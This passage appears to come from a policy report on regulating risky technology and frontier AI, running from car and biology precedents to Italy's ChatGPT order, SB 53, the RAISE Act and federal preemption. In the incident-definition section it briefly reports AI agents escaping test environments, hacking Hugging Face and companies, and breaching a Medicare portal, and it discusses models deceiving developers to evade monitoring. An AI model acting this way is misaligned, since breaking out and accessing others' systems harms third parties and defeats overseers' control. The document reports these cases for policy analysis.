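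All three penalties were for withholding or misreporting information, not for the woman's injuries. They totaled about $2.1 million, a small sum for a subsidiary of General Motors. The suspension was much more serious because it stopped Cruise's business in its home city. General Motors stopped funding the taxi service in December 2024, but it cited the cost of expansion and growing competition, Fortune (2024) reported.

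### Self-driving cars in 2025 and 2026

NHTSA still mostly deals with companies one at a time. In October 2025 it began investigating Waymo, the largest American driverless taxi operator, after one of its cars drove around a stopped school bus in Atlanta. Waymo recalled its software that December.

In July 2026 the head of NHTSA addressed the whole industry about a "clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with emergency vehicles (Claims Journal, *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says*, 2026). The agency wanted solutions by the end of the month (Popa, *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference*, 2026).

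General standards are taking longer, and NHTSA is still working out what a safe automated driver is five years after it ordered companies to report crashes. The government is developing requirements for how driverless cars behave on the road, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). An entry in the Office of Management and Budget's regulatory agenda describes a plan to ask the public how NHTSA should measure the safety of such cars.

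In September 2026 NHTSA opened an investigation into comma.ai, which makes the driver-assistance software openpilot. Lambert (2026), in *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3*, reported that cars had hit stopped vehicles in all five crashes and that 11 other people were injured.

NHTSA had already ordered comma.ai, in October 2016, to answer questions about a driver-assistance kit it planned to sell. The company's founder, George Hotz, cancelled the kit rather than deal with regulators, and about a month later he published the software for anyone to download. The agency had only asked for information, but the software became harder to control as a result. An AI developer under similar pressure could release a model's weights.

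### The recombinant DNA moratorium

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy it inside bacteria. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Other scientists worried that the altered bacteria might escape and spread cancer, and Berg put off the experiment.

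In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists worldwide to defer two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself in bacteria. Nobody had fallen ill, and the signatories acknowledged that they were judging a potential risk with little data.

The moratorium had no legal force, but scientists generally observed it. Few laboratories could do the experiments, and their researchers knew each other and shared materials. Stanley Cohen, also at Stanford, had developed a small ring of DNA that carried genes into bacteria. When laboratories wanted it, he asked them to agree not to use it for the riskier experiments.

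In February 1975 about 140 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed to replace the moratorium with graded precautions. Riskier experiments would need more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not easily survive outside them, and scientists would not do the most dangerous experiments. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued guidelines based on this approach and made them a condition of its grants. Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, lost some of his federal funding after he used recombinant DNA in patients abroad in 1980 without the required approval.

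Companies that took no NIH money were outside the guidelines, and NIH could only ask them to comply. Congress considered several bills to cover everyone but passed none. The city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT, then passed an ordinance that also applied to companies.

NIH began relaxing its guidelines in the late 1970s, as evidence grew that the dangers were smaller than scientists had feared. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, later regretted it. Others credit the precautions with keeping public trust and preventing stricter laws. The full moratorium lasted only about seven months, and the scientists who called for it had also asked for a meeting to decide what should follow.

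### Pauses on gain-of-function research

*Gain-of-function* research changes an organism to give it new abilities. The disputed experiments make viruses or bacteria more harmful or contagious, often to learn how they might evolve. In 2011 two teams revealed that they had made a bird flu virus that could spread through the air between ferrets. Flu researchers then voluntarily paused such work for about a year.

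In October 2014, the White House paused new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. It asked researchers who already had funding, or who used private money, to stop such experiments voluntarily. The pause followed several accidents at US federal laboratories that year, including one that may have exposed dozens of workers to anthrax.

The pause initially affected 21 NIH projects, but NIH later exempted ten. Some of the exempt work adapted the MERS virus to mice so that scientists could test treatments. The government had defined the danger so broadly that it included research that might protect people. NIH lifted the pause in December 2017, and its parent department began to review the riskiest proposals before NIH could fund them.

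On 5 May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that ended federal funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research in China and other countries of concern, and suspended it for such research elsewhere until the White House science office had written a new policy. Institutions that broke the rules could lose federal life-science grants for up to five years. NIH suspended dozens of projects that summer, but the science office missed its September 2025 deadline for the new policy, which left scientists unsure what the ban covered.

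Even this order did little about research that received no federal money. It called for a strategy to govern such research, and for proposals to Congress where the government lacked the necessary powers.

### Pressure on AI developers

Grant conditions would hardly affect the leading AI developers, because investors and customers pay for their work. Governments can threaten to withhold contracts, but a developer with enough private customers can afford to refuse. An agreement among scientists would also be harder to sustain than in 1974, when biologists who waited risked losing credit for a discovery. An AI company that waits may lose customers and investors to a competitor. In March 2023 thousands of people, including prominent AI researchers, signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best, but no leading developer paused.

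Scientists can still warn of dangers early, as Berg did, because the people who build a technology are often the first to see them. But the government then needs some way to bind people who disagree with the warning.

Compulsory reporting is easier to copy because a government can require it before anyone has agreed on what a safe model is. Lawmakers have since required it for AI. Deciding what to report is difficult because an AI model may misbehave in ways that only its developer can detect, whereas a car crash leaves damage that other people can see. The law would therefore need to specify what a report must contain and, in light of the Cruise case, penalise omissions as well as false statements.

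## 2023–2024: the first orders against chatbots, and pledges for the most powerful models

Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, issued Europe's first orders against chatbots. The EU had no AI law yet, so the Garante used the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. It could act within days because every public chatbot handles personal data. Governments had no comparable law for the dangers that most worried many AI researchers, such as a model that helps someone build a weapon, so they relied mainly on pledges from developers.

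### Italy's order against ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023 a bug showed some ChatGPT users the titles of other people's conversations. OpenAI, ChatGPT's maker, said the bug might also have exposed names, email addresses, and the last four digits and expiry dates of subscribers' credit cards. Garante privacy, Italy's data protection authority, opened an investigation after press reports about the bug, according to its *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024). On 30 March its president used powers under Article 58 of the GDPR to sign an urgent order that temporarily barred OpenAI from processing the personal data of people in Italy. The order took effect as soon as OpenAI received it.

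The leak prompted the investigation, but the order mostly concerned other problems. According to Liguori and Foco (2023), in *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation of the processing*, the regulator found that OpenAI had not told people how it used their data and had no proper legal basis for training its models on that data. It also found that ChatGPT sometimes gave false information about people, and that OpenAI did not check users' ages even though its terms required them to be at least 13.

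Under the GDPR, a company must be able to show that it has a lawful reason for using personal data, so the Garante did not have to prove that ChatGPT had hurt anyone. OpenAI had 20 days to report what it had done to comply, and Fortune (2023) put the maximum fine at €20 million or 4% of global revenue, whichever was higher.

A chatbot cannot answer people without processing what they type, so OpenAI blocked users in Italy. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would "of course defer" to the Italian government, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT reinstated in Italy but OpenAI still under review* (2023). The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared programmers in Italy with those elsewhere in Europe and estimated that the Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days of the block, then recovered. Use of tools to bypass internet blocks rose at the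 same time, so the order probably kept out fewer people than it seemed to.

OpenAI's managers met the authority by video on 5 April. Six days later the Garante offered to suspend the ban if the company met a list of conditions, which Garante privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) sets out. By 30 April, OpenAI had to:

- publish a notice explaining how it used people's data for training, and show it to Italian users before they signed up or returned;
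- stop citing its contract with users as the legal basis for training on their data, and rely instead on their consent or on its own "legitimate interest", which the GDPR weighs against people's rights;
- let people object to this use of their data, even if they had never used ChatGPT;
- let people have false information about them corrected or, if that was technically impossible, deleted;
- ask users their age and turn away minors.

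It also had to run a publicity campaign by 15 May and submit a plan for proper age checks by the end of that month.

ChatGPT returned to Italy on 28 April, about four weeks after the block. Cyprus Mail's *ChatGPT is available again to users in Italy, spokesperson says* (2023) reported that OpenAI would make its privacy policy more visible and give people across the EU a form for objecting to the use of their data in training. The company chose legitimate interest as its legal basis. It was still studying how to correct false statements and offered deletion in the meantime. Its age gate admitted 13- to 17-year-olds who said a parent had agreed.

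OpenAI could make these changes to forms, notices and the sign-up page without retraining a model, which helps to explain the quick settlement. The authority had named defects that a company could fix in a few weeks, as the FAA did when it grounded aircraft over a missing door panel in 2024.

The conditions with later deadlines caused more trouble. OpenAI ran newspaper notices and gave an interview to *La Repubblica*, but the Garante objected that the company had done so without its prior agreement, which the order required. For age checks, OpenAI proposed using Yoti, a British firm that can estimate age from a selfie with an average error of 1.79 years.

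### The fine and its annulment

In December 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month information campaign on radio, television, newspapers and the internet. According to Garante privacy (2024), OpenAI had failed to notify the authority of the data breach, had trained ChatGPT on users' data without identifying an adequate legal basis, and had not informed people properly or checked their ages. The authority took the company's cooperation into account when setting the fine. OpenAI replied that the fine was nearly twenty times its Italian revenue in the period, according to PYMNTS's *Italian Authority Fines OpenAI $15.6 Million for Alleged GDPR Violations*. That would put the revenue at roughly €800,000.

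OpenAI appealed to the Court of Rome. In March 2025 the court suspended the fine, on condition that the company provide a guarantee for the full amount. On 18 March 2026 it annulled the decision because the Garante no longer had jurisdiction (Tribunale di Roma, 2026). If a company has its main European office in an EU country, that country's authority leads on cross-border cases. OpenAI had no such office when it launched ChatGPT, so any national authority could act. But Ireland's authority formally recognised the company's Irish subsidiary in February 2024, nine months before the Garante decided on the fine.

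The Garante had sent Ireland the files on violations that might still be continuing and kept those it considered finished. The court rejected this division. It relied on a 2019 opinion of the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities. Under that opinion, a pending case should move to the new lead authority unless there is already a final decision. The judge reasoned that, under the Garante's division, a court would have to examine the violations before it could tell which authority was allowed to investigate them.

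ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026) notes that the court did not rule on the accusations, and predicts that the Irish authority will take them up. The legal commentary *Establish, Then Escape?* says it probably cannot, because Ireland had no connection with OpenAI's conduct before the company opened its Irish office. If that is right, a developer could launch a product, break the law, and then end every pending case by opening an office. The commentary suggests that the EU's Court of Justice may have to settle the question.

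The court did not annul the order that blocked ChatGPT in 2023. National authorities can still take urgent measures against a company with an office elsewhere in the EU, for at most three months. Italy's power to stop a chatbot quickly is therefore more secure than its power to punish the developer afterwards.

### Replika and DeepSeek

The Garante had used the same approach against Replika eight weeks before it acted against ChatGPT. Replika, made by the American company Luka, lets people create a virtual friend, therapist or romantic partner. On 2 February 2023 the authority ordered Luka to stop processing Italian users' data, after press reports of risks to children and emotionally vulnerable people (JD Supra summarises the order). It fined Luka €5 million in 2025, and the company appealed. Replika had an age check when Luka was fined, but Garante privacy's *AI* described it as still deficient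 in several respects.

The third case involved DeepSeek, a chatbot that millions of people had downloaded within days. In January 2025 the Garante questioned the two Chinese companies behind it, which answered that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. The authority found this entirely unsatisfactory and issued an urgent order the same day, 30 January, according to Garante privacy's *Intelligenza artificiale* (2025). OpenAI had negotiated because it wanted to return to the Italian market and had reason to fear fines, but a company that denies being subject to the law has less reason to negotiate. DeepSeek had also published its model's weights, so people in Italy could still run copies that the order did not reach.

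In all three cases the authority acted first and investigated afterwards, and in two of them it was concerned about children's access. Privacy law suited these problems, but it would have been a poor basis for stopping a model that gave good instructions for making a pathogen while protecting personal data.

### Promises from the leading developers

On 21 July 2023 President Biden met seven companies at the White House: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They promised to test their models before release, partly with independent experts, and to protect unreleased weights from theft. They also promised to share information about risks, let outsiders report flaws, develop ways to mark AI-made content, and publish what their models could and could not do. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) does not specify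 which tests the companies had to run or what result should stop a release.

Jones Day's *Leading Technology Companies Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023) called the commitments non-binding. In principle, the Federal Trade Commission can treat a broken public promise as deception, but it is hard to prove that a company has broken promises this general.

Britain hosted the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm, but it created no duties for companies. Britain and the United States each announced an institute to test models, and several developers agreed in principle to let governments test their models before release. The American institute later became the Center for AI Standards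 and Innovation (CAISI).

The pledges became more specific at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Sixteen companies, including Zhipu from China and G42 from the United Arab Emirates, agreed to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in February 2025. Each framework would define the level of risk the company considered intolerable. The company would not develop or release a model if it could not keep the risk below that level.

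This resembled a prohibition notice, except that the company set the limit, judged whether it had crossed that limit and decided whether to stop. Some signatories missed the deadline for publishing a framework. In 2025 dozens of British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its commitments by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing details of the safety tests. Google said it had kept its commitments, and no regulator had the power to settle the dispute.

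### Compulsory reports under a defence law

Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 made one part of this compulsory. It used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president direct industry for national defence and collect information from it. Companies training models above a very high threshold of computing power had to tell the Commerce Department about their training plans, how they protected the weights, and the results of their safety tests. They did not need permission to continue, and the order did not prevent them from releasing a model even if its test results were alarming.

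The order also told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks (Federal Register, 2023). Until the department found a better test, any model would count if its training took more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations on a sufficiently powerful cluster.

The order called only for a study of open-weight models, noting that they could bring substantial benefits but that users could remove their safeguards. In July 2024, the Commerce Department concluded that there was not enough evidence to restrict these models and recommended that the government monitor the risks.

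A brief from the Mercatus Center, a free-market research institute, argued that the president had exceeded his powers under the Defense Production Act. Earlier presidents had used the Act for tangible supply and production crises, and the brief objected to turning it into a general power to regulate AI. The objection is stronger against controls on what companies may build than against requests for information about it, because the Act expressly allows the government to gather information from industry. The courts never had to decide whether the order went too far. The Commerce Department proposed a rule for regular reports in September 2024 but did not complete it, and President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

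CIO Dive reported that Trump had called the requirement to submit safety tests overly burdensome. His administration changed its position in June 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos model made the security risks harder to dismiss.

### The licensing debate

Licensing goes further than reporting because it lets a government stop a dangerous model. On 16 May 2023 Altman proposed to a Senate subcommittee a new agency that would license the development of AI above a certain level of capability and could revoke licences. He also called for safety standards, including tests of whether a model could copy itself and escape its developer's control, and audits by independent experts. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, supported a new agency at the hearing. Christina Montgomery of IBM preferred to regulate particular uses of AI, with stricter rules for riskier ones.

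That July, Markus Anderljung and colleagues published a fuller case in *Frontier AI Regulation*. Several worked at leading AI companies, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They argued that ordinary product regulation would be poorly suited to the most capable models because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, safeguards can fail after release, and copies can spread quickly. They wanted governments to develop safety standards, require developers to register and report, and be able to enforce the standards, possibly through licensing. Under the standards they suggested, developers would assess a model's risks before release, let outside experts examine it, and monitor for new dangers afterwards.

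Critics suspected that large companies were asking for rules that only they could afford to follow. The AI researcher Jeremy Howard argued in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), a reply to Anderljung and colleagues, that strict licensing would concentrate power in a few companies and governments. He wanted governments to regulate harmful uses and leave model development open. The suspicion was reasonable, since established companies in many industries have used licensing to keep out competitors. But the risk from powerful models could still be real, and a law can exempt small developers.

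Developers cannot recall open-weight models once they are released, so a licence that required them to be able to withdraw a dangerous model could amount to a ban on publishing the weights of the most capable models. Defenders of open models argued that publishing weights lets outside researchers find flaws and keeps small companies and universities from depending on a few suppliers.

There was also little evidence of severe harm. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), a review by Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, found that most studies had not measured how much an open model added to what people could already do with, for example, a search engine. This was a fair criticism of the studies of the time. Supporters of licensing answered that waiting for proof could mean waiting for the first disaster, as the United States had done before it required safety evidence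 for drugs.

Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed a licensing framework in September 2023, but Congress did not enact it. In May 2025 Altman told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous. Members of Congress have since introduced new licensing bills.

### California's SB 1047

California came closest to a binding safety law in this period. Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, and the legislature passed it in August. The bill covered models whose training cost over $100 million and used more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations, as well as some expensive modified versions of them. It was meant to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

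Before training such a model, a developer would have had to write a safety plan, protect the model from theft and be able to shut down every copy it controlled. It could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It would also have had to hire an outside auditor every year and report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours.

The bill did not require developers to get prior approval. California's attorney general would have had to sue, and a judge could then order a developer to stop or to pay damages. If a violation caused death, injury or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and 30% for later violations. An earlier version would have created a new state agency and let the attorney general seek penalties before any harm or imminent threat,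 but legislators removed both provisions after the industry objected.

OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. Anthropic asked for changes, and after legislators made some of them, it concluded that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Among prominent AI researchers, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported the bill, while Fei-Fei Li warned that it would harm universities and open-weight models. The shutdown duty applied only to copies the developer controlled, but a developer that published its model's weights might still have been liable for what others did with them.

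Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected mainly that the bill selected models by cost and size, which could give the public a false sense of security because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it ignored whether a company used a model in a risky setting, and that it applied strict standards even to basic functions of large models.

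Newsom was right that computing power is a crude measure of danger. But his point about small models was a reason to cover more developers, which would have burdened the startups that the bill's opponents wanted to protect. He agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe to act, and asked a group of experts including Li to advise on a replacement. Exactly a year after the veto, he signed SB 53, a narrower law that relies mainly on disclosure and incident reports.

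## 2024–2025: laws that set thresholds and reporting duties for frontier developers

SB 53 applies as soon as a developer starts training a large enough model, even if no one has complained about it. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws. Legislators had to decide in advance which models to cover and which events developers must report, and both decisions have proved difficult.

### Training compute as a threshold

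All three states identify frontier models by their *training compute*, the number of arithmetic operations that computers perform to train a model. The European Union uses the same measure in its AI Act, which became law in 2024. Developers can estimate it with a rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

*Parameters* are the model's weights, and *tokens* are the words and fragments of words in the training text. For each token, predicting what comes next takes about one multiplication and one addition per weight. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more operations per weight, for a total of about six.

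A model with 400 billion parameters that trains on 15 trillion tokens therefore needs about

6 × (4 × 10<sup>11</sup>) × (1.5 × 10<sup>13</sup>) = 3.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations.

This is above the EU's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> and below California's 10<sup>26</sup>. The largest version of Llama 3.1, which Meta released in July 2024, was almost exactly this size. A model with 400 billion parameters would have to train on about 42 trillion tokens to reach California's threshold.

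The EU presumes that a model above its threshold is a *general-purpose AI model with systemic risk*, a legal category with extra safety duties. The developer can argue that its model does not belong in this category, and the European Commission can add models that used less compute but are just as capable. California's threshold is part of the legal definition, so only the legislature can change it.

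Compute has practical advantages as a legal threshold. Developers know roughly how much they will use before training starts, so they can tell whether the law will apply. Large training runs need thousands of specialised chips, which are hard to hide. More compute has also generally produced more capable models.

But developers keep finding ways to get more ability from less training. DeepSeek's V3 model, released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. It trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the formula gives about 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. That is a third of the EU's threshold, but DeepSeek reported results close to those of the best American models.

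A developer can also use *distillation*, which means training a small model on a large one's answers, to pass on much of the large model's ability cheaply. New York's original bill covered distilled models that cost more than $5 million in computing, according to Willkie (2025), but the final law does not mention them. Training compute also excludes the computing a finished model uses when it reasons for longer about a problem, which can greatly improve its answers.

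SB 53 addresses one weakness of compute thresholds by counting the compute used for later fine-tuning and other modifications as well as the original training run. The legislature acknowledged in the preamble that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might one day pose catastrophic risks and require another law. California's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the law's definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that.

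Tests of what a model can do would measure danger more directly, but nobody can run them until the model is at least partly trained, and the results depend on how hard the testers try to draw out dangerous abilities. Company size is much easier to check but is a poor measure of danger, since a start-up with billions from investors and no sales could train a frontier model.

The three states use all of these measures. Compute determines who is a frontier developer, and revenue determines who has the heaviest duties. Large developers must also assess their models' abilities against thresholds that they set themselves. The compute threshold is crude but reasonable for this purpose, because a developer whose harmless model exceeds it has to do some paperwork but can still release the model.

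### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a *frontier developer* as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. A *large frontier developer* is one that, together with its affiliates, also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) called the bill the first frontier AI safety law in the United States. The law took effect on 1 January 2026.

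Every frontier developer must publish a short report when it releases a new model, with basic facts such as the model's intended uses. Large developers must add summaries of their assessments of *catastrophic risk*. The law defines this as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. It counts only incidents in which the model does one of three things:

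- gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

Large developers must also publish a *frontier AI framework*, similar to those companies promised at the Seoul summit. It describes how they test for dangerous abilities, protect unreleased weights, decide whether to release a model, and manage the risks of using it internally. Every three months, they normally have to send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of their assessments of the risks from internal use. Developers may remove trade secrets and security details from what they publish, but they must keep the full version for five years.

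A large developer faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it breaks its own framework, fails to report an incident, or misleads the public about catastrophic risk. The Seoul pledges had no such penalty. But each company still sets its own limits, and it can loosen them if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

Only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalty. A company with revenue of $500 million a year takes in more than $1 million a day, so the fine alone is unlikely to deter it. Late amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million, according to an analysis for the California Legislature.

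SB 53 does not let the state delay or withdraw a model. It also lacks the shutdown mechanism and mandatory testing that SB 1047 would have required, as Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* points out. Under SB 53, a judge can issue an injunction only to protect employees whose company tries to silence or punish them for warning about a danger.

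*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report by Scott Singer and colleagues for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, defends this approach. Singer and colleagues argue that governments may entrench bad rules by acting too early or leave people exposed to serious risks by waiting. SB 53 is meant to produce evidence for better rules later. Companies design their own safeguards and disclose how well these work, and officials check the companies' claims. They add that California still has to strengthen its ability to evaluate models and make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. Two of the writers have since taken jobs with interested parties, one at Anthropic and one at the state office that receives the reports.

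### New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, before California passed SB 53. The New York bill was much stricter than SB 53 and prohibited large developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The attorney general could ask a court for an injunction, and Willkie put the maximum fines at $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

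Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 after negotiating changes with legislators, and signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The final text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeats California's main definitions almost word for word. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that revenue replaced compute in the definition of a large developer. The amendments also removed the ban on dangerous releases and the attorney general's power under the Act to seek an injunction. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, the law lacks the outside audits and whistleblower protections of earlier drafts.

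New York added one requirement that resembles a licence. From 1 January 2027, a large developer may not develop, release or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a *disclosure statement*. The statement only has to give the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts. It contains no safety results, and the Act does not let officials reject it because a model is dangerous. A company that fails to file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day.

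A more important difference may be that a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services can write rules, including rules that require further safety reports, without waiting for the legislature. Large developers pay the office's costs.

Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) identify it in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* as the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other, and bars the developer from making the fee depend on the result. The developer must give the auditor access to unredacted documents and, within 30 days of receiving the audit, publish a summary and a redacted copy.

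The audit covers the company's compliance and internal controls rather than the safety of its models, so an auditor could find that a company had fully followed a weak framework. Even so, an outsider with access to the full documents is more likely to notice a broken promise than an official who sees only what the company publishes.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
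|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe it happened | 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe it happened |
| Deadline if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
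| Disclosure statement | No | Every two years | Every year |
| Outside audit | No | No | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Power to stop a dangerous release | No | No | No |

### What counts as an incident

The three laws define a *critical safety incident* in the same four ways:

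- Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
- A loss of control over a frontier model causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to produce such behaviour.

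Developers therefore do not have to report the theft of a frontier model's weights unless someone is hurt. SB 53's whistleblower chapter has a slightly broader definition that includes thefts leading to property damage, but that definition does not apply to developers' reports.

In 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped their test environments and hacked Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models. Another OpenAI agent breached a portal for Australian Medicare statistics. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) concluded that no breakout so far had clearly met the states' definition.

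The first three parts of the definition clearly don't apply in these two cases, because nobody was hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion. Whether the fourth applies is less clear. An agent that escapes from a test environment has got past its developer's controls, but it may not have deceived anyone at the company. It is also unclear whether the exception for tests applies if the test was an exercise in hacking. The developer is the first to judge whether the episode demonstrated a materially higher catastrophic risk.

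New York's original bill would have made these cases easier to classify. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* lists among the bill's reportable incidents a model acting on its own in a way no user had requested, and a critical failure of technical controls. Either would have counted only if it provided evidence of increased risk of critical harm, so a company could still have disputed whether an incident met that condition.

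A narrow definition would keep the number of reports manageable. Agents often do small things that nobody asked for, and reports of all of them would overwhelm a state office with few AI specialists. A state could instead limit reports by using facts that a company can easily check, as NHTSA did for crash reports with criteria such as whether an air bag went off. For example, it could require a report whenever a model gains unauthorised access to someone else's computer, whether or not the developer thinks the episode was dangerous.

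A short reporting deadline achieves little if the law's definition of a reportable incident excludes the event. Fischer and Presta note that OpenAI waited a month before telling the Australian government about the Medicare breach. Google told the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test only after nearly two months, when *The Wall Street Journal* asked. Congress has not clearly required companies to report such breakouts either, and the EU's definition of a serious incident may not cover them.

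### The federal campaign against state laws

President Trump's repeal of Biden's order in January 2025 ended the federal duty to report safety tests, and Congress did not replace it. Republicans in Congress then tried to bar states from regulating AI for ten years, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop the proposal. Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model for Other* (2025) contrasted California's SB 53 with the administration's light approach to regulation.

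On 11 December 2025 Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the order required the attorney general to create a task force solely to challenge these laws. States with "onerous" AI laws would lose access to some federal broadband money, and the Commerce Department had to publish a list of such laws by 11 March 2026.

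Manatt's *The Coming AI Preemption War* explains that an executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself. Congress can *preempt*, or override, state law by passing a statute. Without such a statute, the administration has to persuade a judge that a state law conflicts with the Constitution or existing federal law. Baker Botts' *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* therefore concludes that creating the task force did not change what any AI company had to do.

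The attorney general set up the task force on 9 January 2026 with the Justice Department memo *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026). The Commerce Department missed its deadline and still had not published the list in late April, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*.

On 24 April the Justice Department joined a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI against Colorado. The law dealt with discrimination by AI systems in areas such as mortgage lending and student admissions, not catastrophic risks. Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) notes that it was the only state law Trump's order had named. The Justice Department argued that laws like Colorado's force AI models to produce false results. Colorado replaced the law with a weaker one in May, before any court had ruled.

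On 1 July the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) asked for comments on a proposed statement that federal rules override state laws like Colorado's where they conflict. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reported that Colorado had already repealed the law at the centre of the proposal. EPIC, a privacy group, replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law.

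Despite the order, states were increasingly regulating AI six months after Trump signed it, although many had turned to narrower bills, according to *Trump tried to block state AI regulations, but some states are forging* (Levy, 2026). Illinois enacted SB 315 within a week of the FTC's vote. The administration may have had more influence in Colorado, but the state had other reasons to change its law, including objections from business.

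The frontier safety laws may be harder to challenge in court than Colorado's. SB 53 places only a modest burden on the largest developers because they were already publishing frameworks voluntarily. The three laws also let a developer meet its incident-reporting duties by following a federal standard that the state has recognised as equivalent, though Illinois will recognise one only if it includes independent audits. Manatt still named SB 53 as a likely target on free-speech grounds, since a court could treat compulsory disclosure as compelled speech.

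U.S. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan proposed a draft in June 2026 that would have preempted state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Their FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new duties on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. On 19 November, Trahan called for a federal minimum instead, Broadband Breakfast reported. States could keep more protective laws under a federal minimum, so New York could keep its 72-hour reporting deadline even if Congress gave developers 15 days.

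## April–July 2026: the US order that took two Anthropic models offline

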